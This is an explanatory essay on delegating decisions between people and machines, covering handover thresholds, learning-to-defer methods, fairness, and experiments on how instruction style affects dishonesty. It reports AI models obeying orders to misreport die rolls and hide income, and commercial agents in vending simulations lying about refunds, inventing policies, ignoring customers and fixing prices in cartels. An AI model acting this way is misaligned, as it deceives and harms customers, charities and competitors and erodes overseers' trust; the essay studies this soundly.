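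Participants considered the two machines about equally competent. They rated the 3.5 machine slightly higher on moral trust (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7) and overrode it less. It also did better on a composite score for human control. The score builds on an evaluation method that Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman developed from a focus group of five experts (*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, 2024).

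None of this shows that the team made morally better decisions under either threshold. The closest measure, the share of victims rescued, ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. Most participants saved everyone, and neither the threshold nor the type of explanation made a detectable difference. The simulation also limited the harm a bad decision could do, because firefighters always turned back when a participant sent them into excessive danger. Both machines followed firefighting guidelines, so a participant who took over a decision may sometimes have made it worse.

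The study also had no comparison group in which people chose for themselves which decisions to make. The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. Verhagen says in his thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), that the findings still need testing in realistic conditions with people from the field.

### Explaining features or explaining consequences

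For each decision, the machine showed participants the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. One group saw only this. A second group also saw how far each feature of the situation moved the score up or down from the score for an average situation. The third group instead saw what could go well or badly under each option.

Feature contributions show the operator why the score is 4.80, and consequences show her what she is leaving to the machine. For example, the fire may spread if the machine evacuates people first, or falling iron may block the exit if it puts out the fire first.

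People who saw the consequences took back more decisions than either of the other groups. With the 5.0 machine, they intervened more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups intervened at about the same rate regardless of sensitivity. Intervening more on sensitive decisions is roughly how an attentive supervisor should behave. Feature contributions, the more technical kind of explanation, had no detectable benefit over showing nothing extra.

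The effect was small overall, and intervening more often is not necessarily better. People who saw the consequences also took back more decisions in most of the lower ranges of sensitivity, where the researchers counted intervention as inefficient. A list of things that could go wrong may simply make people nervous. Verhagen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people accepted more moral responsibility, and interviews with 22 participants give this some support. Participants who saw consequences cited control and responsibility five times as reasons for taking over, while those who saw nothing extra never did. But participants who saw feature contributions also cited them four times.

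Showing consequences looks like the better choice for an operator who has to decide quickly. Feature contributions are probably more useful to whoever checks that the score works as intended. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand for four decisions known in advance. A machine in a less predictable setting would have to generate its own, and a one-sided list could bias the operator's decision.

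### Handing over to whoever is less likely to be wrong

A sensitivity score doesn't measure whether the person would decide any better than the machine. Methods called learning to defer take this into account. Since the 1950s, engineers have built classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that handing over a case is a mistake if the person who gets it is even less reliable. For example, a program that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment should still make the prediction itself if the doctor is worse at detecting them.

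Their method trains the machine on the errors of the whole team. If s is 1 when the machine hands a case over and 0 when it keeps it, the loss for that case is

(1 − s) × machine's error + s × (person's error + cost of asking).

Training minimises the total error plus a penalty for each case handed to a person, so the machine learns to hand over a case when the person's expected error plus the penalty is lower than its own expected error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that, with no penalty, the best rule hands over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. They also gave a practical way to train the machine's predictions and its handover rule together.

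Suppose the machine has an 80 per cent chance of being right about a patient and the doctor has an 85 per cent chance. If the hospital counts the doctor's time on the case as 0.03 of an error, the expected loss from handing over is her 0.15 chance of error plus 0.03, or 0.18. That is less than the machine's 0.20, so the doctor gets the case. If she is busy and her time counts as 0.07, the total is 0.22 and the machine keeps the case.

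Training the two parts together matters because it lets the machine specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with invented data that fall into two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the machine is too simple to learn both. Training the machine alone would fit it to all the data, and it would probably do badly on both groups. If training takes the expert into account, the machine can concentrate on the smaller group and hand over the rest.

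A machine should hand over decisions more readily when an error would do more harm. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simple rule for a machine that treats the person's answer as correct. The machine should hand over when its chance of being right is below 1 − (burden of asking ÷ harm of a wrong decision). The threshold is 75 per cent if a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking, and 98 per cent if it is fifty times as bad. Setting this ratio is also a moral decision, because someone has to judge how many minutes of a doctor's time are worth spending to prevent one wrongly refused organ.

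Learning to defer also needs past cases with known right answers. Biopsies provide these for tumours by confirming the diagnosis, but there may be no known right answer when the choice is between a longer life and the ability to speak. A developer can train the machine on a panel's choices instead, but it then learns to predict agreement with the panel.

### Why accuracy alone can be unfair

The basic loss counts every error equally, whoever suffers it. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and a doctor has time for 100 cases. The machine alone would make 90 errors in the majority, 30 of them on the 100 hardest cases, and 20 in the minority. The doctor would make 10 errors on those hard majority cases and 15 on the minority cases. Giving her the hard majority cases would prevent 20 errors, while giving her the minority cases would prevent only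 5, so the most accurate rule gives her the majority cases. The majority's error rate falls from 10 to 7.8 per cent, and the minority's stays at 20 per cent.

If the hospital considers this unfair, it has to put fairness into the rule. Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between groups in false positives and false negatives. A weight on the penalty sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. They tested this on records of criminal defendants and patients. When the simulated decision-maker was strongly biased, the machine learned to hand over fewer cases, and at different rates for the two groups, which counteracted some of the bias. All the human decision-makers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how real judges or doctors would respond.

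A fair machine and a fair person can still form an unfair team, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) note in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, so checking them separately isn't enough. In an extreme example, a machine and a loan officer would each approve half of the applicants in group A and half in group B. The machine hands the officer the A applicants it would have rejected and the B applicants it would have approved, and the officer approves half of each set. The team then approves 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B.

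Charusaie and Samadi's method looks for the most accurate rule that keeps both the gap between groups and the share of cases handed to a person within set limits. The rule may leave some handovers to chance, because finding the best rule without chance can take an impractical amount of computation. That would be hard to explain to an applicant who fared worse as a result.

Methods for passing decisions from a machine to a person do not always include fairness constraints. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method with no explicit fairness constraint and says that users should take this into account. It adds that in a loan system, the pattern of which decisions go to a person could reveal applicants' demographic details.

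### The person's error rate changes

Learning to defer relies on an estimate of where the person goes wrong, which means collecting many of their past decisions. Staff may reasonably object to a system that keeps a record of their mistakes. The estimate can also go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases early in the morning but only 71.70 per cent late in the morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 for every 100 healthy women.

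Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and sends that person fewer cases when accuracy drops. It did better than standard methods, though again with simulated people. The system can learn about the person's accuracy only from cases that it has handed over and somebody has later checked. For a decision about whom to rescue first, that check may come too late or not happen at all.

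The handover rule can also cause human errors. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard methods hand over a disproportionate share of whichever type of case was rare in training. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When 90 per cent of the pictures showed smooth galaxies, people classified 62 per cent of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72 per cent when the two types were equally common. After giving the same answer many times in a row, people seem to have doubted themselves and wrongly switched, although the evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

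This result concerns galaxies rather than moral decisions, but the same effect could occur in any system that sends someone a one-sided stream of cases. An operator who has approved nine rescues in a row might refuse the tenth because a refusal feels due. Telling operators that their cases are not a balanced sample would probably help.

### Decisions the machine never hands over

Learning to defer may leave a grave decision to the machine because the machine is slightly more accurate, while a sensitivity threshold may send the same decision to an exhausted operator. A reasonable compromise is to reserve for people the decisions that the public insists a person should make, and to assign each remaining decision to whichever of the two, person or machine, has the lower expected error. A decision that the machine wrongly keeps may still go unreviewed.

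One cause is that the rule omits something that matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which a software agent hands a decision to a person when its chance of success is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. The formula has no term for moral weight. An agent could confidently reject a tenant's request for a cheap repair without handing over the decision, even if the tenant's child has asthma and the repair would remove mould. The firefighting formulas also have gaps. The one for rescues, for example, omits the number of firefighters who would have to go in.

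Another cause is overconfidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and asked them either to act on their own prediction or to hand the decision to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they handed decisions over. Some did so half of the time only when their accuracy was down to about 54 per cent, while others did so at over 90 per cent. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicted this. A hospital that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how many decisions reach its doctors.

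DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved one small model's decisions about when to hand over by training it to work out, step by step, the expected cost of acting. It then made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task it was not trained on. But it needed to be given the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

Designers can add triggers that don't depend on the sensitivity score. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and signs that the machine is drifting from its task. Novelty is particularly useful because the score may be wrong in a situation unlike anything in the training data. People should also inspect a random sample of the decisions the machine kept, since looking only at handovers can't reveal decisions it should have handed over but didn't.

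### Thresholds that follow staffing

The number of people on duty can determine what counts as morally sensitive. In standard learning to defer, as Pesenti and colleagues describe it, developers choose the share of cases that the machine should handle alone, then look for the threshold that produces it. If that share is 90 per cent, people get about 10 per cent of the cases, however many cases are serious. When a fire brigade loses two operators, a manager can raise the share to 95 per cent, and the machine then makes the extra decisions even though no one has concluded that they matter less.

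There is little direct evidence about how often this happens in working teams, but the firefighting study suggests that staff might not notice it. Almost half of its participants missed the difference between getting 71 per cent of the decisions and getting 19 per cent.

It is better to set the threshold on moral grounds first, then work out how many people it requires, and then decide whether the service can run with the people available. If a manager changes the threshold anyway, the system should record who did it and why. A middle band can also save time while still giving borderline decisions some scrutiny. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes letting routine tasks run smoothly and requiring justification or manual intervention as uncertainty rises. For decisions between 3.5 and 5.0, the firefighting machine could list the consequences and pause briefly so the operator can object.

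### Handing over too late

A machine can hand the right decision to a person but do so too late for the person to make it. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), requests for approval can be too frequent or too technical, or can arrive after the decision that mattered. For example, if a robot asks whether to enter a room when it no longer has time to take any other route, the operator has little left to decide.

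A sensitivity threshold can make this worse, because decisions often become more sensitive as time runs out. In the rescue formula, each minute adds 0.05 to M. If the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the fire source, M passes 3.5 when 59 minutes remain, but it passes 5.0 only when 29 minutes remain. Six seconds stood for a minute in the simulation, so those 29 minutes gave the participant less than three minutes of real time for everything that still had to happen.

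The machine could have warned her earlier. With 40 minutes left, M is 4.47, and the formula predicts that it will pass 5.0 eleven minutes later if nothing changes. A better rule would hand over the decision when the formula predicts that M will cross the threshold within the time a person needs to understand the situation and act. Designers would have to measure that time with real operators, including how long it takes to get their attention.

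Designers also have to decide what the machine does if nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent can pause, notify someone by email and resume once they approve. This is fine for a purchase, but in a burning building, waiting for an answer amounts to choosing the default. If the default is to keep firefighters outside, the victim may die, and if it is to send them in, the firefighters may die.

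## Designing how people instruct the machine

Before a machine can make a decision or hand one over, someone has to tell it what to do. Suppose a hospital must treat emergency patients within four hours, and a manager assigns a software agent to run the waiting list. She could write a rule for each situation, give the agent last year's records to imitate, or just tell it to get every wait under four hours. The agent could meet that goal by calling in another doctor, or by recording patients as treated when a nurse first greets them. If the manager gives only the goal, she doesn't have to say which of these she wants.

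### Rules, examples and goals

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of an instruction changes how honest people are. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary with the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

The studies mainly used the die-roll task. In its classic form, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a large group that reports an average of 4.5 almost certainly includes liars. People's behavior in the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, even though the task looks artificial.

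Köbis and colleagues used an online version with ten rolls, worth one cent per point. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen. They added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Showing the rolls on a screen let the researchers see exactly who cheated and by how much. It also gave participants less privacy, which tends to make people more honest.

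In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine. There were three ways to instruct the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | Every number matched the roll | About 75% |
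| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from | Chose the honest set | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Chose the accuracy end | 12 to 16% |

These participants had no choice about delegating. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could still report the rolls themselves. About half delegated whichever interface they got, although the researchers had expected the vaguer ones to attract more people. Those who chose to delegate cheated about as often as the people who had been given no choice. This suggests that the machine did not mainly attract people who already planned to cheat, since cheating should then have been more common among those who chose it.

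The result for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People clicking at random would have looked honest 14 per cent of the time, which is about what happened. But participants were probably not clicking at random. In a later experiment with the same dial and labels, 31 per cent of people chose maximum profit and only 11 per cent chose maximum accuracy (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*). Köbis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

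The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people gave the machine explicit rules. A participant who tells a machine to report every 2 as a 6 has spelled out the lie and can't blame a vague instruction. Yet about a quarter of people who gave explicit rules cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported for themselves. Delegating seems to make dishonesty easier even when the instruction is clear.

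### Who carries out a dishonest order

People now instruct many machines in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a language model. Based on the reports the writers said they wanted, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. Independent raters who read the instructions put the figure at 40 per cent, so some writers may have understated what they wanted. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

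The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer of the instructions wanted. When the writer wanted a six reported every time, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines.

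In a second task, which was closer to everyday life, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross, so hiding income took money from a charity that most of them strongly supported. Participants wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent). When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time.

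In the tax results, the human agents were no more likely than the machine to reject outright an order to hide all the income. Each declared the full income in 35 per cent of cases. But people more often moderated the dishonest order, with 39 per cent hiding only part of the income, which the machine rarely did.

A hospital clerk would probably refuse less often than these agents did. The agents gave up at most 50 cents or a dollar by disobeying a stranger, whereas a clerk who refuses to alter arrival times may have to face her manager the next day. Some clerks would still refuse, and replacing all of them with software removes that check.

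Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the machines less obedient. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 with three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
- a prohibition on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances

Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's own instruction. Without any message, Llama obeyed 79 per cent of the orders to cheat fully on the die rolls, and the other models obeyed 98 per cent. The prohibition at the end of the user's instruction worked best on both tasks, though it did not always stop the models from complying. On the die rolls, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations of message and position.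 The three newer models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about honesty, which would be by far the easiest message to add to every system, did little to stop them.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and that the model rarely refused harmless ones. This is encouraging because, in the earlier tests, such instructions worked less well in the system prompt than elsewhere. But a plainly harmful request is easier to recognise than a manager's order to tidy up some arrival times. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. These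 case studies show that such failures still happen, but not how often.

Giving the model time to reason may help. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning made several openly available models more honest in moral dilemmas, though within a narrow set of scenarios.

### Why vague orders make cheating easier

Most people like to think of themselves as honest, so cheating bothers them even when nobody else will find out. Köbis and colleagues propose that giving a machine a vague instruction makes cheating bother them less. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the extra money without describing the lie or even knowing how the machine will produce it. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, who led the study with Köbis, compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax and ignoring how they do it, instead of telling them exactly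 how to lie on the form.

The dial could affect people's choices for two reasons. People may not know what the machine will do, or they may know quite well but find "maximize profit" a comfortable description of it. Showing people what each setting does should help in the first case, but in the second the designer would have to change the wording.

Engelmann and colleagues tested the two separately, giving 788 people the same seven-point dial. Half could preview, for every setting, the numbers the machine would report for ten example rolls and their total. Half saw the ends of the dial labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About a quarter of the participants got each combination of preview and labels.

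The preview made no detectable difference to how much cheating people chose. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, on a scale where 7 is maximum cheating. People with the preview tried an average of 7.5 settings before choosing, compared with 2.8 for people without it. They were also better at predicting what the machine would pay them, so they chose their settings understanding how it would cheat for them.

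The moral labels reduced the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share choosing maximum cheating fell from 31 to 20 per cent, and the share choosing full honesty rose from 11 to 30 per cent. The average bonus fell from £0.51 to £0.46. An honest bonus was £0.35, so the labels removed about a third of the dishonest gain.

This counts against the simplest version of Köbis and colleagues' explanation, in which people cheat because the machine's methods are hidden from them. It fits better with the idea that people avoid describing their own conduct as cheating. But the labels may have told some people what the rule was, rather than making them feel worse about breaking it. In a paid experiment, "maximize profit" could sound like something the researchers allow, while "maximize cheating" makes clear that they consider high reports against the rules. Participants rated high settings as less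 permissible under the moral labels, which fits both interpretations, and they reported little guilt in every group.

Even with "maximize cheating" printed on the dial, 70 per cent of people still asked for at least some over-reporting. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments with explicit rules, only about 25 per cent did. The comparison is rough because the participants and definitions of honesty differed, but it suggests that renaming a vague goal reduces cheating less than making people write out what they want.

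The preview in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment showed participants their own gain but nobody else's loss, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing the harm to others would restrain them. In the firefighting study by Verhagen and colleagues, people who saw what could go wrong for victims and firefighters took back more decisions from the machine. Similarly, a hospital manager might go ahead with a plan when shown that it would avoid 40 breaches of the four-hour target, but hold back when shown that it would make 40 patients wait longer for a doctor.

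People cheated more when they gave the machine explicit rules than when they acted on their own. A likely reason is that they felt they shared the responsibility with the machine. Ignorance and comfortable wording don't explain the difference. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger who had no say, a setup known as a dictator game. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which would make the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code, but the process then took much longer.

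About 35 per cent of participants still involved ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less than the others. Generous people, who would normally have given more, were more likely to choose this option, as were participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used the model to ease the discomfort of keeping the money. They designed a control condition, with an ordinary program in place of ChatGPT, to separate this effect from the distance that any go-between creates. But because participants chose whether to involve the model, some other difference between those who did and those who did not could account for part of the gap in giving.

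If this is right, clearer instructions will reduce dishonesty but not remove it, because a manager who explicitly tells the agent to alter arrival times may still feel that the agent did it.

### When the only instruction is to make money

In the cases so far, the dishonesty began with a person who wanted it, or at least its benefits. A goal can also lead a machine into misconduct that nobody intended. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial language models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profit. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the models had no instructions for or against cutting corners.

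The models found suppliers, set prices and answered complaints. They also denied refunds by claiming defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid handling returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member discovered another undercutting the agreed prices.

The simulation charged models for the computation they used, so longer reasoning cost them more. In their reasoning logs, some models went from deciding refunds carefully to rejecting most requests, often without looking at them. A real company could create the same pressure unintentionally, for instance by capping what an agent may spend on computation for each complaint.

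Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about intent in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, although they used records from the same simulation. They examined 2,583 emails between competing models in 20 simulated years and classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. All 20 runs contained misaligned emails, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent.

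About 65 per cent of these emails contained a false statement that the researchers could check against the simulation's records. For 218 of the misaligned emails, they could also read a summary of the model's reasoning. Only 33 of these summaries confirmed a dishonest intention, mostly in cases of collusion. In the main analysis, none confirmed a dishonest intention behind a false factual claim. The summaries leave things out, so the true number of dishonest emails is probably higher. But many of the false statements may have been careless. Models made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73 per cent of these cases, the model had read those records within the previous simulated day.

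Telling an agent "Do not lie" may stop it from inventing a policy, but it won't do much to prevent mistaken claims about whether it paid a refund. Telling it to check first may not be enough either, since claims made immediately after a relevant check were false at least as often as other claims. It would be safer to have a separate program compare each statement with the records before it goes out. Li and colleagues used such a program to find the false claims after they were made.

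The odds that a model's email would be misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the model was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it had recently received a misaligned email from the same competitor. These are correlations, and the one for low stock was weaker when other language models classified the emails. They suggest that an instruction tested without these pressures could lead to worse conduct when the agent is short of supplies or dealing with a dishonest partner.

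In at least some runs of this simulation, the prompt told the models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. That may partly excuse their conduct, since a model could read the instruction as permission to act ruthlessly, particularly in something that looks like a game. A human manager would still know that it doesn't cover cheating customers. Neither Soltes and Jung nor Li and colleagues compared this profit goal with the same goal plus a list of forbidden conduct, so their results can't show how much misconduct a better instruction would have prevented.

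Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It also earned less, but honesty may not be the reason, since it did worse on an unrelated benchmark too. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 then told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

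An agent can do well without misconduct, however. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead of Claude Opus 5 even though it gave customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5 over six runs. The reasoning of Opus 5 in one run was that it could keep more money by leaving requests for refunds unanswered, with no obvious penalty. When people give an agent only a goal, its conduct depends heavily on how its developer trained it. A company that gives the same instruction to a model's next version may therefore get quite different behaviour.

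### How far small games can be trusted

A participant in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Larger sums would be more tempting, but lying for them would probably also feel worse and carry more risk, so it's hard to say whether people would cheat more or less. Participants also faced no punishment, had no colleagues and didn't have to come back to work the next day. The manager who orders false arrival times could lose her job, but her hospital has missed a target for months, which puts her under pressure that no participant felt.

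The tax task resolves some of the doubts, because it had a victim and a rule that everyone understands. But Köbis and colleagues used it only with instructions in ordinary language. The large differences between rules, examples and goals come entirely from die-roll tasks, as does Engelmann and colleagues' result about wording. Delegating to a machine has made people behave better in some cooperation games, so the effect of delegation also depends on the task.

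The ranking of the interfaces is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. It appeared in two experiments, with mandatory and voluntary delegation, and the differences were large. Real managers would probably not be most honest when they only had to name a goal, but the experiments are not good grounds for expecting 85 per cent of them to cheat.

### Choosing the form of instruction

Explicit rules have the best evidence of any method for keeping the person giving instructions honest, but they take a lot of work to write. Six rules cover every roll of a die, but an emergency department has far too many situations to write a rule for each, and an agent that can act only on written rules will be of little use in a new one. Writing rules only where the goal conflicts with honesty should provide most of the benefit. The manager could leave the agent free to rearrange staff and rooms, but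 specify that a patient's waiting time ends when a doctor begins the examination, and that only a named clerk may correct an arrival time.

A language model can reduce the work by drafting the rules itself. Given the four-hour goal, it could list its planned actions and ask the manager to approve each one. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of this list matters. "Update treatment timestamps at first contact" is accurate, and a manager under pressure might well approve it. "Record patients as treated before a doctor has seen them" describes the same act but is harder to accept. Researchers would still need to test whether this works, and whether people start approving items without reading them after the first week.

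Moral wording has almost no downside where a setting really is dishonest. But most ways of making a profit or shortening a queue are legitimate, so labelling the whole goal as cheating would be false and would hurt sales. Designers can use words like "cheating" only for particular actions, so they first have to work out which actions deserve them.

Prohibitions have the same difficulty. The most effective one in Köbis and colleagues' tests named the exact task, so someone has to foresee each way of cheating. Rahwan points out that the best place for it, the user's instructions, is also impractical, because a user who wants to cheat won't forbid it. But an employer could add the prohibition automatically, as the researchers did in their experiments. A hospital's software, for example, could attach it to any instruction that involves waiting times. This would make the agent somewhat less useful.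 If it may never change an arrival time, it can't fix a typing error, so it needs a way to pass corrections to a person.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Köbis and Rahwan make two further proposals. One is to let people keep doing the task themselves. After trying both options, 74 per cent of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it. Suppose half of the staff delegate through a goal-based interface and 15 per cent of them are honest, while the other half do the work themselves and 95 per cent are honest. Overall honesty would then be 55 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if everyone had to delegate. The hospital would lose much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so this makes most sense for short tasks where the temptation to cheat is strong, such as signing off the monthly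 waiting figures.

The other proposal is to log who gave which instruction. Logs may deter people who expect someone to read them, but Rahwan notes that a record of "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether the user meant it innocently. A log of explicit rules is much better evidence of intent, which is another reason to require rules where the stakes are high.

Organisations also instruct machines by choosing which ones to buy. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A hospital that buys whichever agent achieved the shortest waits in a trial could pick a dishonest one without noticing. Before signing the contract, the hospital should compare a sample of the agent's recorded times with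 the times at which doctors actually saw the patients.

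## Fixing rules in advance for a machine to follow

Suppose two neighbouring hospitals agree to take each other's emergency patients whenever one of them is full. On a busy night, the manager of the hospital with free beds has a reason to break the agreement, because every patient she accepts means more work for her staff. If she decides that night, she may claim to have no room. If she had to write a rule for the transfer software a month earlier, she might well have told it to accept patients whenever at least three beds were free.

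In the die-roll experiments, people who delegated to a machine cheated more. The hospital example suggests that delegation could also make people behave better, because they must choose a policy before the temptation arises.

### The games researchers use

Most of the evidence comes from simple games played for money. The hospitals' agreement is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hospital gains by breaking the agreement, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. The table gives one possible set of payoffs, with hospital A's points first.

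| | B accepts patients | B refuses patients |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts patients** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A refuses patients** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B accepts, A gets 5 points by refusing and 3 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and 0 by accepting. The same is true for B, so each hospital does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Two hospitals that care only about their own points therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both accepting.

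Three games matter here besides the dictator game, in which the recipient has no say. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so cooperating is better for a hunter only if the other cooperates too. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to clear it but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the collective-risk game, a group pays into a shared fund over several rounds, and if the fund misses its target, the players will probably lose whatever they kept.

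### Programming a car before the journey

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested the idea on simulated self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019).

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each player's car had stopped, and the player could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half the players decided on the spot, and half programmed the car beforehand. Over ten repetitions, the players who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off more often, whether they considered themselves selfish or generous.

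In later experiments, people who programmed the car paid less attention to the immediate reward, which may explain the effect. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game with no cars, and it didn't depend on whether the other players cooperated. It persisted even when people could change their program at any time, which suggests that much of the effect came from thinking ahead and that the program didn't have to be binding.

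Gratch told the Army Research Laboratory that earlier work on human go-betweens had led the researchers to expect machines to make people more selfish. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation among people who programmed their vehicles in advance, so more than one team has found this result.

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) suggests that the benefits of fixing rules in advance may not depend on having a machine follow them. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People who acted through a software agent proposed fairer divisions and rejected unfair ones more often than people who played directly. In one experiment, participants who used no agent but thought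 through the possible offers and stated their decisions beforehand rejected unfair offers about as readily as those with agents. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit by having people record their decisions on a form before their shift.

Having to prepare for every case may also make people consider the other side. A month ahead, the hospital manager doesn't know which hospital will be full, so it is in her own interest to write a rule she would accept whether her hospital is full or has free beds. This doesn't apply if her hospital nearly always has free beds.

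Fairer rules can also lead to fewer agreements. In the 2018 bargaining experiment, participants facing someone who kept making unfair offers were less likely to reach an agreement when they acted through an agent. Holding out for a fair split is reasonable when bargaining over money, but a patient waits in an ambulance if two hospitals' programs fail to agree on which hospital will take them.

A machine that steps in at the right moment can also encourage people to be considerate, even when they haven't planned ahead. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 300 people drove robotic vehicles remotely in pairs. They were still driving themselves, but automatic braking made them give way more often.

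### Committing to a plan in a group

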